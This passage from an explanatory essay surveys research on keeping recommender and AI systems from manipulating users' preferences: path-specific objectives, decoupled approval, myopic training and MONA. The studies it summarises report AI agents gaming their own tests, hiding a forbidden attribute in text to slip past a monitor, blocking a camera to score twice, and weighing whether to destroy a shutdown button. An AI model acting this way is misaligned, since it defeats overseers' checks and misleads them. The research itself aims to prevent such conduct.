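The full diagram has a robust state, a delicate state, an action and a reward at every step. The two states and the action at one step affect both states at the next step. An action can therefore change a reader's preferences directly, or indirectly through the robust state. For example, a site might change which friends she hears from, and those friends might then change her mind.

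From the current decision onwards, Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrows from actions and the robust state to the next delicate state. They keep the arrow from one delicate state to the next, so preferences can still develop, and the arrows from preferences to reward, so the system still has to find out what people like.

To score a candidate action a, the designers first choose a default action $\bar a$ and a policy π that stands for what the system will do at later steps. They work out the values $Z_{\bar a}$ that the delicate state would take after the default action. Then they compute the total reward from taking a now and following π later, but wherever a function calls for the delicate state, they supply $Z_{\bar a}$. The result is the *path-specific objective*:

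$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

Strictly, a path-specific effect also subtracts the reward from the default action, but that amount is the same for every candidate action, so it doesn't change which one scores highest. On the site, with apolitical posts as the default, political posts score 30 and apolitical posts score 40, so the system shows apolitical posts.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective leaves no instrumental control incentive on Z. Once the two kinds of arrow are removed, no directed path leads from the present action to any later delicate state, so by the criterion in *Agent Incentives* the edited graph rules out the incentive. The real world still contains the arrows, but the edited graph is the right one to inspect because, by Pearl's definition, the path-specific effect of an action in the real model equals its total effect in the edited model. An agent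 that is optimal for the path-specific objective is therefore an ordinary reward-maximising agent in the edited model, and has only the incentives that the edited graph allows.

The system may still change people's preferences while it pursues something else, because the objective neither penalizes such changes nor rewards keeping preferences constant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such an agent does not *intend* to affect the delicate state (here, people's preferences). The agent is safe only if that state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad.

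### An ice cream, a river and a person in the way

In the paper's smallest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the shorter of two routes, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
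| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short way, earning a return of 10. To judge the outcome, Farquhar and colleagues also compute an "oracle" score that deducts 11 for barging, so the standard agent scores 10 − 11 = −1. The example represents cases where nobody can specify that penalty, although a designer could add it in this toy problem.

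The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person stays on the path whatever it does. Under that assumption, barging and then taking the short way earns nothing, because the short way is still blocked. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it and scores 1 on both measures. Its return is a tenth of the standard agent's, but Farquhar and colleagues consider this the correct result because they assume the reward leaves out something that matters.

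In the next version, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of taking a random action at each step, so it sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, it takes the short way and collects the reward of 10.

| Agent | Return | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last two figures differ by about 0.53. At 11 points per offence, that means the agent barges by accident in roughly one episode in twenty. An agent that took the long way even after an accident would incur the same penalties and miss the larger reward, so its oracle score would be lower. Farquhar and colleagues argue that in many cases we want an agent to respond this way to changes in the delicate state, as long as it doesn't cause them on purpose.

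### Three ways to fill in the preferences

The objective needs values for preferences that never come about, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to get them. The most principled is a *policy baseline*. Designers choose a policy they trust, simulate what would happen under it and use the resulting preferences. This requires a good simulation of the whole system. Designers who lack one but know roughly how preferences tend to develop can use a *state baseline*, a rule that predicts the next preferences from the present state. Where preferences change little, designers can use a *fixed state*, which assumes no change.

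All three ways of filling in the values remove the incentive because the values don't depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. Farquhar and colleagues add that the values shouldn't depend on the policy being trained either, because if they did, the usual proofs that learning settles on an optimal policy would no longer apply. If designers fill in the preferences that the trained policy would really produce, the objective becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again and the incentive returns.

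The choice of default can decide what the system does. Suppose the site's owners choose political posts as the default, perhaps because the site has always shown them. The system then scores both kinds of post using the opinions the reader would have after political posts had made her angry. Political posts score 60 and apolitical posts score 35, so the site shows political posts. It still has no incentive to make her angry, because her opinions are the same in both calculations.

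The designer must also choose which moment's state to hold fixed. Farquhar and colleagues' formal summary uses the current state, so each new decision starts from the person's preferences at that time. They also mention using the initial state, and do so in a simulated recommender. The barging example needs the current state, because an agent that kept assuming the person was standing on the short path would take the long one even after an accident had cleared the way.

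### What happens to a Bob who has already drifted?

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob rejects conspiracy theories in his natural state but wants them once he is influenced. Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss Bob, so what follows is an inference from their definitions, using the current state as the fixed state.

While Bob still has his natural preferences, the system uses them to evaluate every plan. Showing him the posts loses 100 at each step, however long the horizon, so the system doesn't show them.

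Now suppose that a friend, or an older recommender, has already influenced him. The system scores its options with his preferences held at their current value. Showing a post scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100, so it shows the post, which keeps him influenced. It makes the same calculation at each step, so he doesn't recover, even though the system gains nothing by keeping him this way. If he recovers by himself, the system leaves him alone from then on, whereas the initial-reward system would go back to showing him the posts.

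A policy baseline of doing nothing gives the same result. Bob is forecast to return to his natural state at the next step, but his current preferences still score the current action. The forecast preferences score all later steps, and the current action does not change those scores. The post therefore wins by 100 to −100. Bob is still influenced at the next decision, and a new forecast starts from that state. To free him, designers would have to start the forecast before the drift began and decide how far back that was.

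Random actions make this a practical problem. If Bob's system chooses at random 10 per cent of the time, as the ice-cream agent does, and splits those choices evenly between its two options, it takes the wrong action, by its own scoring, 5 per cent of the time. One accidental post converts natural Bob, and one accidental pause restores influenced Bob. Each mistake is equally likely at each step, so in the long run he spends half his time in each state. He would be influenced about 5 per cent of the time under the initial-reward objective with a record from natural Bob, and about 95 per cent of the time under real-time reward with a long horizon.

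Starting afresh at each decision stops the system from holding people to an old record of their preferences after they change their minds. But it also makes every change the new starting point, including changes the system caused by accident.

### Why experiments can't measure the objective

For a single step, a site could estimate the direct effect from data. If no unmeasured factor affects both opinions and clicks, and nothing else influences how posts change opinions, Pearl's formula is

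$$\sum_z \big[E(Y \mid x, z) - E(Y \mid x^*, z)\big]\,P(z \mid x^*)$$

For each kind of opinion z, the site subtracts the click rate for apolitical posts from the click rate for political posts, then weights the difference by how common that opinion is under the default, which is apolitical posts. It then adds up the weighted differences. Suppose apolitical posts leave 80 per cent of readers calm and 20 per cent stirred up. With the click rates in the table, the effect of political posts is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 25 = −3 points.

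Over several steps this breaks down. Pearl had noticed that some path-specific effects can't be worked out from data even in well-behaved models, and he left open which ones. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found the answer. Call the treatment X and the outcome Y. No set of experiments can determine the effect if some variable W satisfies three conditions: an open path leads from X to W, an open path leads from W to Y, and a blocked path also leads from W to Y. If no such variable exists, and no hidden factor affects two of the variables at once, experiments are enough. (Farquhar and colleagues restate the condition with a stray negation, which reverses it.)

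Avin and colleagues call W a *recanting witness*, because it has to behave as if the treatment had happened along one path and as if it hadn't along the other. Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Pneumonia is the recanting witness if we ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. We need to know whether each patient would have pneumonia with AZT, because pneumonia itself affects survival, and whether they would have it without AZT, because that affects which antibiotics they would take. A trial observes each patient in only one of those conditions.

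In the path-specific objective, the robust state at the next step corresponds to the pneumonia. Suppose the posts a reader sees affect whether she keeps talking to her neighbours, and these conversations affect both how often she visits the site and how her opinions develop. The objective needs the conversations she would have under political posts to calculate her visits, and the conversations she would have under apolitical posts to calculate her opinions.

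The proof by Avin and colleagues uses a pair of models to show why averages aren't enough. Adapted to the neighbours example, the models divide readers into three equal groups, and the table shows which readers keep talking to the neighbours.

| Group | World A, apolitical posts | World A, political posts | World B, apolitical posts | World B, political posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
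| Second third | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Last third | Yes | No | No | No |

In both worlds, two thirds of readers keep talking after apolitical posts and one third after political posts. Every randomised trial would give the same results in either world. But in World A the type of post changes every reader's behaviour, while in World B it changes the behaviour of only one reader in three. The path-specific objective depends on that difference.

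Later work only partly solves the problem. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory that avoids nested hypotheticals, so that questions about direct and indirect effects can be tested in future randomised trials. Its results are closely tied to those of the older approach except when there is a recanting witness.

A simulator avoids this difficulty because its designers wrote all its functions and can record its random numbers. They can run the same simulated reader twice with the same random numbers, once after the default action and once after the candidate action. In the second run, they replace the reader's preferences with those from the first and then record the reward. This reward is exact for the simulated reader, but how well it applies to real readers depends on how accurately the simulator models them.

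Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate of the preferences users would have had under the default removes the incentive to change them, since the estimate still doesn't depend on the system's action. But a system that relies on an inaccurate estimate may serve its users badly.

### What designers still have to know and decide

The method also needs a causal graph, and someone has to choose its variables. This is fairly easy for artificial parts such as the reward signal, but it is much less clear how to divide a person's life into variables. The designers must also observe at least part of the delicate state, which is difficult for beliefs. If the agent can't observe everything that matters, the designers can sometimes do the calculation for it during training, provided they can observe the missing information.

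Deciding what counts as delicate is a moral choice. In their simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the service as robust, so the system keeps its incentive to increase loyalty. They think it is fine to build loyalty by giving good recommendations. The proof would still hold if a company classified a user's mood or habits as robust, but the system would then have an incentive to change those too.

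An AI system can sometimes influence the same variable by both honest and manipulative means. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, considers diagrams in which an honest path and a manipulative one pass through the same human-side variable. The ordinary criterion detects an incentive on that variable in both cases, so it can't distinguish honestly earned trust from manipulation. *The Veto Variable* argues that the distinction has to be path-specific. Applied to preferences, this would mean cutting the manipulative path and keeping, say, the path through accurate information. Farquhar and colleagues' construction doesn't separate the two and cuts every path from the system's action into the delicate state.

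### Earlier proposals as different choices of default

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier designs amount to path-specific objectives, each with its own way of filling in Z. The recommender with a frozen click model and the agents that keep their current reward function are both fixed-state versions. Other designs take the default from the system's own behaviour.

Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea that she credits to Chris Olah. An AI chooses an action A, which affects a channel B, and both affect an outcome C with utility U(C). Let d be the system's probability distribution over actions. To evaluate an alternative distribution d′, Taylor draws two actions independently, A from d and A′ from d′. The first determines the channel and the second determines everything else:

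$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\big[U(C)\big], \quad B \sim P(B \mid do(A)), \quad C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

A distribution is optimal if no alternative scores higher when the channel keeps behaving as it does under the original distribution. The default is therefore the system's own policy, so the solution must be consistent with itself.

Taylor tries the rule on an AI with a shutdown button. It can shut down at once, press the button and then shut down, make 10 paperclips (after which people press the button), or destroy the button and make 9. If nobody presses the button, utility is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button and then shutting down, and 0 for either paperclip option. No single action is optimal. If the AI shuts down at once, the button stays unpressed, and given that, making paperclips would be better. If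 it makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and given that, shutting down would be better.

The only solution is for the AI to mix the two actions. If p is the probability of a press, shutting down scores 10p and making ten paperclips scores 10(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.5, so the AI shuts down half the time and makes paperclips the other half, for a score of 5. Destroying the button would score only 4.5, so the rule removes the reason to destroy it. But the real utility is zero either way, because when the AI shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and there are no paperclips, and when it makes ten, somebody presses the button and the paperclips count for nothing.

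A reader commenting on the post pointed out another weakness. Suppose a coin toss decides in advance whether someone will press the button. We would like the AI to look at the coin and prepare, but Taylor's rule draws the channel from a separate hypothetical in which the toss may have gone the other way. Farquhar and colleagues' definition avoids this problem in principle, because its forecast starts from the present state and shares its random terms with the real world.

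*Decoupled approval* also uses the system's own policy as the default. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. The assistant could learn to shift her preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy, or to make her more inclined to give high ratings. Decoupled approval instead draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The assistant carries out one and asks the user about the other, and training uses only her answer.

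Suppose the assistant can do its job, which the user rates at 1, or press a button that adds 10 to every rating, an action she rates at 0. Ordinary training sees 1 for the job and 10 for the button. Under decoupled approval, with both actions equally likely, the button inflates half of all the ratings, whichever action the question was about. The job averages 1 + 5 = 6 and the button 0 + 5 = 5, so training favours the job. In general, if δ(s, k) is the true approval of the queried action k in state s, and c is the amount that tampering adds, the expected update to the policy is

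$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

The second expectation splits into two factors because the two actions are independent. Its last factor is always zero, so the tampering drops out.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and its feedback is stored in the positions of blocks that it can push. A standard agent tampered with the blocks in 78 per cent of episodes and earned an average of 1.0 from apples. The two decoupled agents tampered in 6 and 12 per cent of episodes and earned 13.7 and 11.9. An agent with a tamper-proof reward disturbed the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes and earned 14.8, so some of the decoupled agents' tampering was probably incidental. The approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, not from people.

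The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, but changed preferences often break that assumption. Suppose Bob starts out natural and his ratings follow his table of scores. He rates the queried action after he has experienced the action the system carried out. A conspiracy post makes him rate posts higher and being left alone lower. If the system shows posts half the time, posts average a rating of 0 and being left alone averages −45, so training pushes the system towards more posts. Training has this effect whenever the system shows posts more than about 35 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic forms of corruption.

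Their agents also optimise one step at a time and rely on the user's approval to account for later consequences. *MONA* (2025) combines one-step optimisation with far-sighted approval in a training method. It uses the criterion from *Agent Incentives* to prove that, when the agent acts, it has a control incentive on the state and rewards of the present step but not on those of any later step.

A third group of designs takes its default from a world without the system. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their objective while acting on it. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, which gives a reward of 10, or a doctor, which gives a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such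 a learning process *riggable*, because the agent's choices shift what it can expect to learn.

A process for learning a reward function can be unriggable and still give the agent a reason to manipulate it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded if its side loses. A white win and a black win are each still rewarded with probability one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing at chess is easier than winning. A stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent can only discover them.

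Armstrong and colleagues remove these gains by using a counterfactual reward. An agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write the note itself. If it is told to maximise the reward that somebody *would have* written had the agent never been switched on, writing the note gains it nothing. In a small grid version of the career example, they compared a standard agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked. When both parents would have said "doctor", the standard agent avoided them, left the career officially undecided and went for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 as a doctor. The counterfactual agent went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

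The designers have to choose the counterfactual before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

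## Is it enough to stop the system from planning ahead?

A path-specific objective cuts the arrows that run from a system's action into a person's later preferences. Another design leaves those arrows alone and makes its cut through time. Under a *myopic objective*, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward. In the notation of Carroll and colleagues, the system chooses each action $a_t$ to maximise

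$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big]$$

A myopic system gains nothing by making a user easier to satisfy next week, because next week's clicks don't count towards the score of today's action. Natural Bob prefers being left alone to seeing a conspiracy post, so a myopic system leaves him alone however long it runs. If a myopic version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarising recommender had correctly identified the strong-left user, each right-wing post would lose it 0.3 expected clicks with no credit for the later gain, so it would never show one.

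Myopia is also easy to specify. Designers don't need a causal graph, a forecast of anyone's preferences or a decision about which parts of a person are delicate. But the system loses all long-range planning, including the harmless kind. If a hard exercise today would help the student only next month, a myopic tutor has no reason to set it.

### An outer training loop can bring the incentive back

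*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners meant to be myopic behaved that way. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data that the learner causes, as when the posts a recommender shows change its readers. The paper calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. Myopia only hides the incentive, because the recommender would still be more accurate later if its readers became easier to predict. A change in the training method could lead the recommender to act on the incentive.

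Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Agent's previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a whole point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. A properly myopic agent should still defect every time, so defecting counts as passing this test. Cooperation represents any sacrifice of present reward for a better position later, such as the right-wing posts in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

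A simple learner that ignored future reward passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning a learner's settings. It trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. The reward and each learner's objective stayed the same, but in large populations the learners now often cooperated. Cooperation was more likely with larger populations and more frequent copying.

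One cause is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the learners do, so by the time it compares them, the cooperators are benefiting from their earlier moves. But agents also cooperated when the loop compared them after every step. Even then, a learner's latest reward depends on the situation its previous move created. An agent that switches to defection gains ½ once, then scores −½ at each later step, which ranks it below the cooperators, who score 0.

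To separate the two causes, Krueger and colleagues tried an outer loop that maximised total reward over each interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. They also ran Q-learning with no outer loop and no credit for future reward, and 10 of 30 runs ended up mostly cooperating. If the agent had cooperated and defected equally often on the previous step, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly gets −½ for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so cooperation can look as good as defection. This second result is fragile, because without an artificial first memory and a favourable starting state the agent always learned to defect.

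A second test used ordinary prediction. The learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one, the other is not random at the next step. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above about 0.25. The plain learner again passed, and population-based training with large populations often led to failure.

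Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, learned to predict which article a user would click. Seeing an article at the top of the page always raised a user's interest in that type of article, and the more interested users were in the top article, the more likely they were to return. These rules made some drift inevitable, so they tested whether an outer loop of population-based training would increase it. Over 20 matched pairs of runs, the outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. Only the stronger recommenders showed this effect, and at accuracies below 60 per cent, those with the outer loop caused less drift than those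 without it.

Developers can create an outer loop without this particular algorithm. Suppose a company trains several myopic recommenders, compares how active their users are after a month, and keeps the best one. By the same reasoning, that choice could favour a recommender that happened to make its users easier to retain, even though no training step rewarded this. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case.

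### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If N is larger than the outer loop's interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison. A learner that cooperates therefore lowers its own reward and raises that of the rival that arrives next, so the outer loop no longer selects for cooperation.

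In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the plain learners, except with small populations and short intervals between comparisons. With ten learners and a comparison after every step, agents still cooperated as much as 20 per cent of the time. All the Q-learning runs passed once Krueger and colleagues added swapping.

Swapping assumes that the copies are similar and don't affect one another. With real users, each copy would be a separate group of people, and the groups would become less alike as different recommenders changed them. Krueger and colleagues thought this made swapping unsuitable for their simulated recommender, and when they tried it there, it did not noticeably reduce the drift. Each action also still affects the user under swapping, though a different learner gets the benefit.

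### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. Krueger and colleagues favoured short horizons as a way to avoid incentives for influence. Others gave examples of such incentives within a single step, or argued that a longer horizon could remove some of them. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

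The horizon limits which kinds of influence are possible. If it takes N steps to teach someone a difficult idea, or to manipulate them into accepting a new one, a system with a horizon shorter than N cannot carry out the whole plan during training. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible without ruling any out.

It also determines which kinds are *worthwhile*, as Bob's case showed. Carroll and colleagues' theorem for two preference states, with no randomness and no way back, makes this precise. Call the person's starting preference state $\theta_A$ and the other one $\theta_B$, and let $s'$ be the state that follows the action that moves the person to $\theta_B$. For a policy π that starts from state s and preference state θ, the long-run average reward is

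$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, U_{RT}(\pi, s, \theta, h)$$

where the last term is the real-time reward collected over h steps. Let $\Pi_A$ be the set of policies that never bring about $\theta_B$, and let $s_0$ be the starting state. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0,

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_B) \;-\; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_A} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_A) \;>\; \varepsilon$$

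Then, once the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person. The system loses a limited amount of reward, L, by making the change, but afterwards it gains more than ε per step on average, so it recovers the loss within roughly L/ε steps.

The theorem doesn't specify a safe planning horizon, because the threshold depends on numbers that designers rarely have. For Bob, L is 110 and the gain is 90 per step, so converting him is worthwhile for the system over three or more steps. If influenced Bob scored the posts at 11 instead of 100, the gain would be 1 per step, and converting him would be worthwhile only over more than 111 steps. A system that planned 200 steps ahead would still convert him, though one that planned 50 steps ahead would not.

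A system trained with a horizon of one step gains nothing from influence that lowers its reward at first. But some influence raises reward immediately, and a one-step horizon leaves any later losses from that influence out of training.

### Clickbait

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender that can show clickbait. Users click on it more at first, then become disillusioned with the recommendations and click less on everything. The click rates below are invented.

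| Reader | Ordinary article | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the site | 60% | 80% |
| Disillusioned | 20% | 30% |

Suppose clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned at the next step, and an ordinary article keeps or restores her trust. A recommender with a horizon of one step shows a trusting reader clickbait, because she has an 80% chance of clicking on it and a 60% chance of clicking on an ordinary article. At the next step she is disillusioned, and it shows her clickbait again, because the chances are now 30% and 20%. Over ten steps it gets an average of 0.8 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.5 clicks, compared with 6 if it had shown only ordinary articles.

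A recommender that looks two steps ahead and makes a new plan at every step always shows ordinary articles. With a trusting reader, an ordinary article followed by the best next choice gives 60 + 80 = 140 points, while clickbait followed by the best next choice gives 80 + 30 = 110. With a disillusioned reader, the totals are 20 + 80 = 100 and 30 + 30 = 60. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

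The result is reversed for Bob, whom the one-step system leaves alone and the three-step system converts. The effect of a longer horizon depends on whether the harm eventually lowers the reward. It discourages clickbait because the disillusioned reader clicks less, but it encourages converting Bob because he gives high scores once converted. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no change of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

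### Replacing the system's foresight with an overseer's

The clickbait recommender fails because nothing in its objective represents the reader's future trust. Designers can add this without lengthening the horizon if someone else looks ahead. That is the idea behind MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in *MONA*. They presented the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025. The agent maximises

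$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

at each step, where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. In the clickbait example, an overseer who foresees the reader's disillusionment and takes more than 20 points off clickbait is enough to make a one-step recommender choose the ordinary article.

The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such plans even when nobody recognises them as bad, because the final reward also reinforces the steps that prepared for it. Under MONA, the reward for a preparatory step depends only on how valuable the overseer thinks that step is.

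How capable the agent becomes depends on the overseer. *MONA* proves that the agent is optimal if the overseer's approval equals the true value of each next state under the best policy. If the approval instead reflects how an expert would carry on from each state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But it won't learn good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. The paper's example is "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that at first looked like a blunder to top players. Because of this limitation, *MONA* did not recommend its method for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for later systems whose plans people might be unable to evaluate.

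### MONA's tests

The developers tested MONA in three environments. In two of them, they trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. The model received the same feedback under MONA as under ordinary reinforcement learning, but only ordinary reinforcement learning used the second step's reward to reinforce the first step.

In a programming task, the model first writes tests, then writes the code, and its final score depends on passing its own tests. A second model checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were too easy, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Like a recommender that makes its users easier to please, it weakened the standard that would later determine its score. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a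 separate set of good ones. The developers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected what it learned.

In a loan task, the model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then uses only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never penalised these summaries. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

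The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to block it, while the one-step agent did not. With noise added to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, though, some horizons gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

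*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports rates from the data that MONA's developers released for neural-network agents.

| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These numbers confirm what the released data contain, but Heath did not retrain the agents at full scale. In much smaller new runs, Heath replaced the exact approval with approval from learned models, which is closer to what developers would have in practice. None of these agents learned to hack on a large scale. The best one never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes the poor result to too little training, as the agent had 1,536 training steps compared with about a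 million in the original experiments. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether learned approval is good enough. The learned models also had to predict which actions lead to hacking, whereas one of MONA's attractions is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise a hack.

In another experiment on the loan task, *MONA* replaced the overseer's prediction with a real outcome. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result became the approval for that summary. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its writing. The approval therefore has to depend on whether an action looks sensible in advance, not on how it turned out.

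If a company approves an assistant's advice based on whether users say a month later that they are glad they got it, the assistant can gain by giving advice that changes their preferences so that they end up glad. To avoid this, the overseer has to judge the advice when the assistant gives it.

### Influence that fits inside one step

MONA does not address single-step reward hacking, such as flattering a user to get a better rating for one reply. It provably removes incentives over later steps, but the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval at the present step. MONA can therefore remove the reward for working over several steps to change a user's preferences, but not the reward for influence that earns approval within a single step.

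How much a system can gain by influencing someone within one step depends partly on when the person gives the score. In Carroll and colleagues' notation, the myopic objective scores an action using $\theta_t$, the person's preferences before the action. Suppose Bob instead gives his score afterwards. A conspiracy post converts him and he scores it 100, while doing nothing leaves him natural and earns 10. Even a system with a horizon of one step now gains by converting him. Chatbots whose users rate each reply after reading it are in a similar position.

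The length of a step matters too. If a recommender chooses a whole evening's posts at once, it can stir a reader up with the first few and collect extra clicks on the rest, all within one "myopic" decision. The MONA paper recommends steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and well short of what the agent would need to do serious harm in one step. It warns that this could be a severe constraint for very capable systems.

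Designers can also use an overseer whom the system's actions don't affect. *MONA* describes the recommender with a frozen click model from *Agent Incentives* as a special case of its method, in which the model's predictions serve as the approval. A human overseer could do more than a frozen model, for instance by approving advice that helps someone come to enjoy running. But then the overseer decides which changes in a person are good. Influenced Bob scores a conspiracy post 200 points above being left alone, so the overseer would have to subtract more than 200 points to stop the system from showing it. Deciding whether to do that means choosing between the two Bobs' preferences, and making the system myopic doesn't settle that choice.

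## Does a system with no incentive to change preferences leave them unharmed?

Freezing preferences, cutting causal paths and ignoring future reward all aim to make a system indifferent to changes in what people want. If a news site's reader comes to care about something new, the change doesn't affect the site's score for its present choice, so the site gains nothing by causing or preventing it. But if the posts that readers already like best also make them anxious, an indifferent system keeps showing those posts, because the readers' anxiety doesn't affect its score.

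How much harm this leaves depends on how easily people change for the worse when nothing is trying to change them.

### Manipulable and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed the path-specific objective, call a part of the world *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily cause harm by changing it, and *stable* if actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to do so. They compare something with both properties to a puzzle box, which opens easily with the right pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

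Indifference works well only for states that are both manipulable and stable, like the puzzle box. If a state isn't manipulable, removing the incentive achieves little, because even a system that tried to exploit the state would do little harm. A system can still damage an unstable state without any incentive to change it.

Computer security similarly distinguishes accidents from attacks. Making users type a phrase before they delete a project prevents accidents, but an intruder can type the phrase too. A secret password stops both. Farquhar and colleagues think their method suits states that resist accidents but not attacks, and they give people's preferences as a leading example. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and others pull them in many directions. That is some evidence of stability, but opposing pressures may partly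 cancel out, whereas a recommender may push the same way every day.

Nobody has a general method for proving that a state is stable, but one example of ordinary behaviour leading to a bad outcome is enough to show that it isn't. A manipulable state is by definition one that some sequence of actions would harm, and a system might take those actions for unrelated reasons. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is a matter of degree and has to be assessed empirically. They also point out that earlier proposals, such as frozen click models and decoupled approval, depend on stability, although nobody had said so.

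### A simulated recommender whose users drifted anyway

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing a type of article makes users like it more, and users who click start to visit more often.

The researchers ran the experiment with 100 random seeds, using 20 environments and 2,000 steps per run. Every ten steps, population-based training compared the recommenders and rewarded those whose users had become loyal and predictable.

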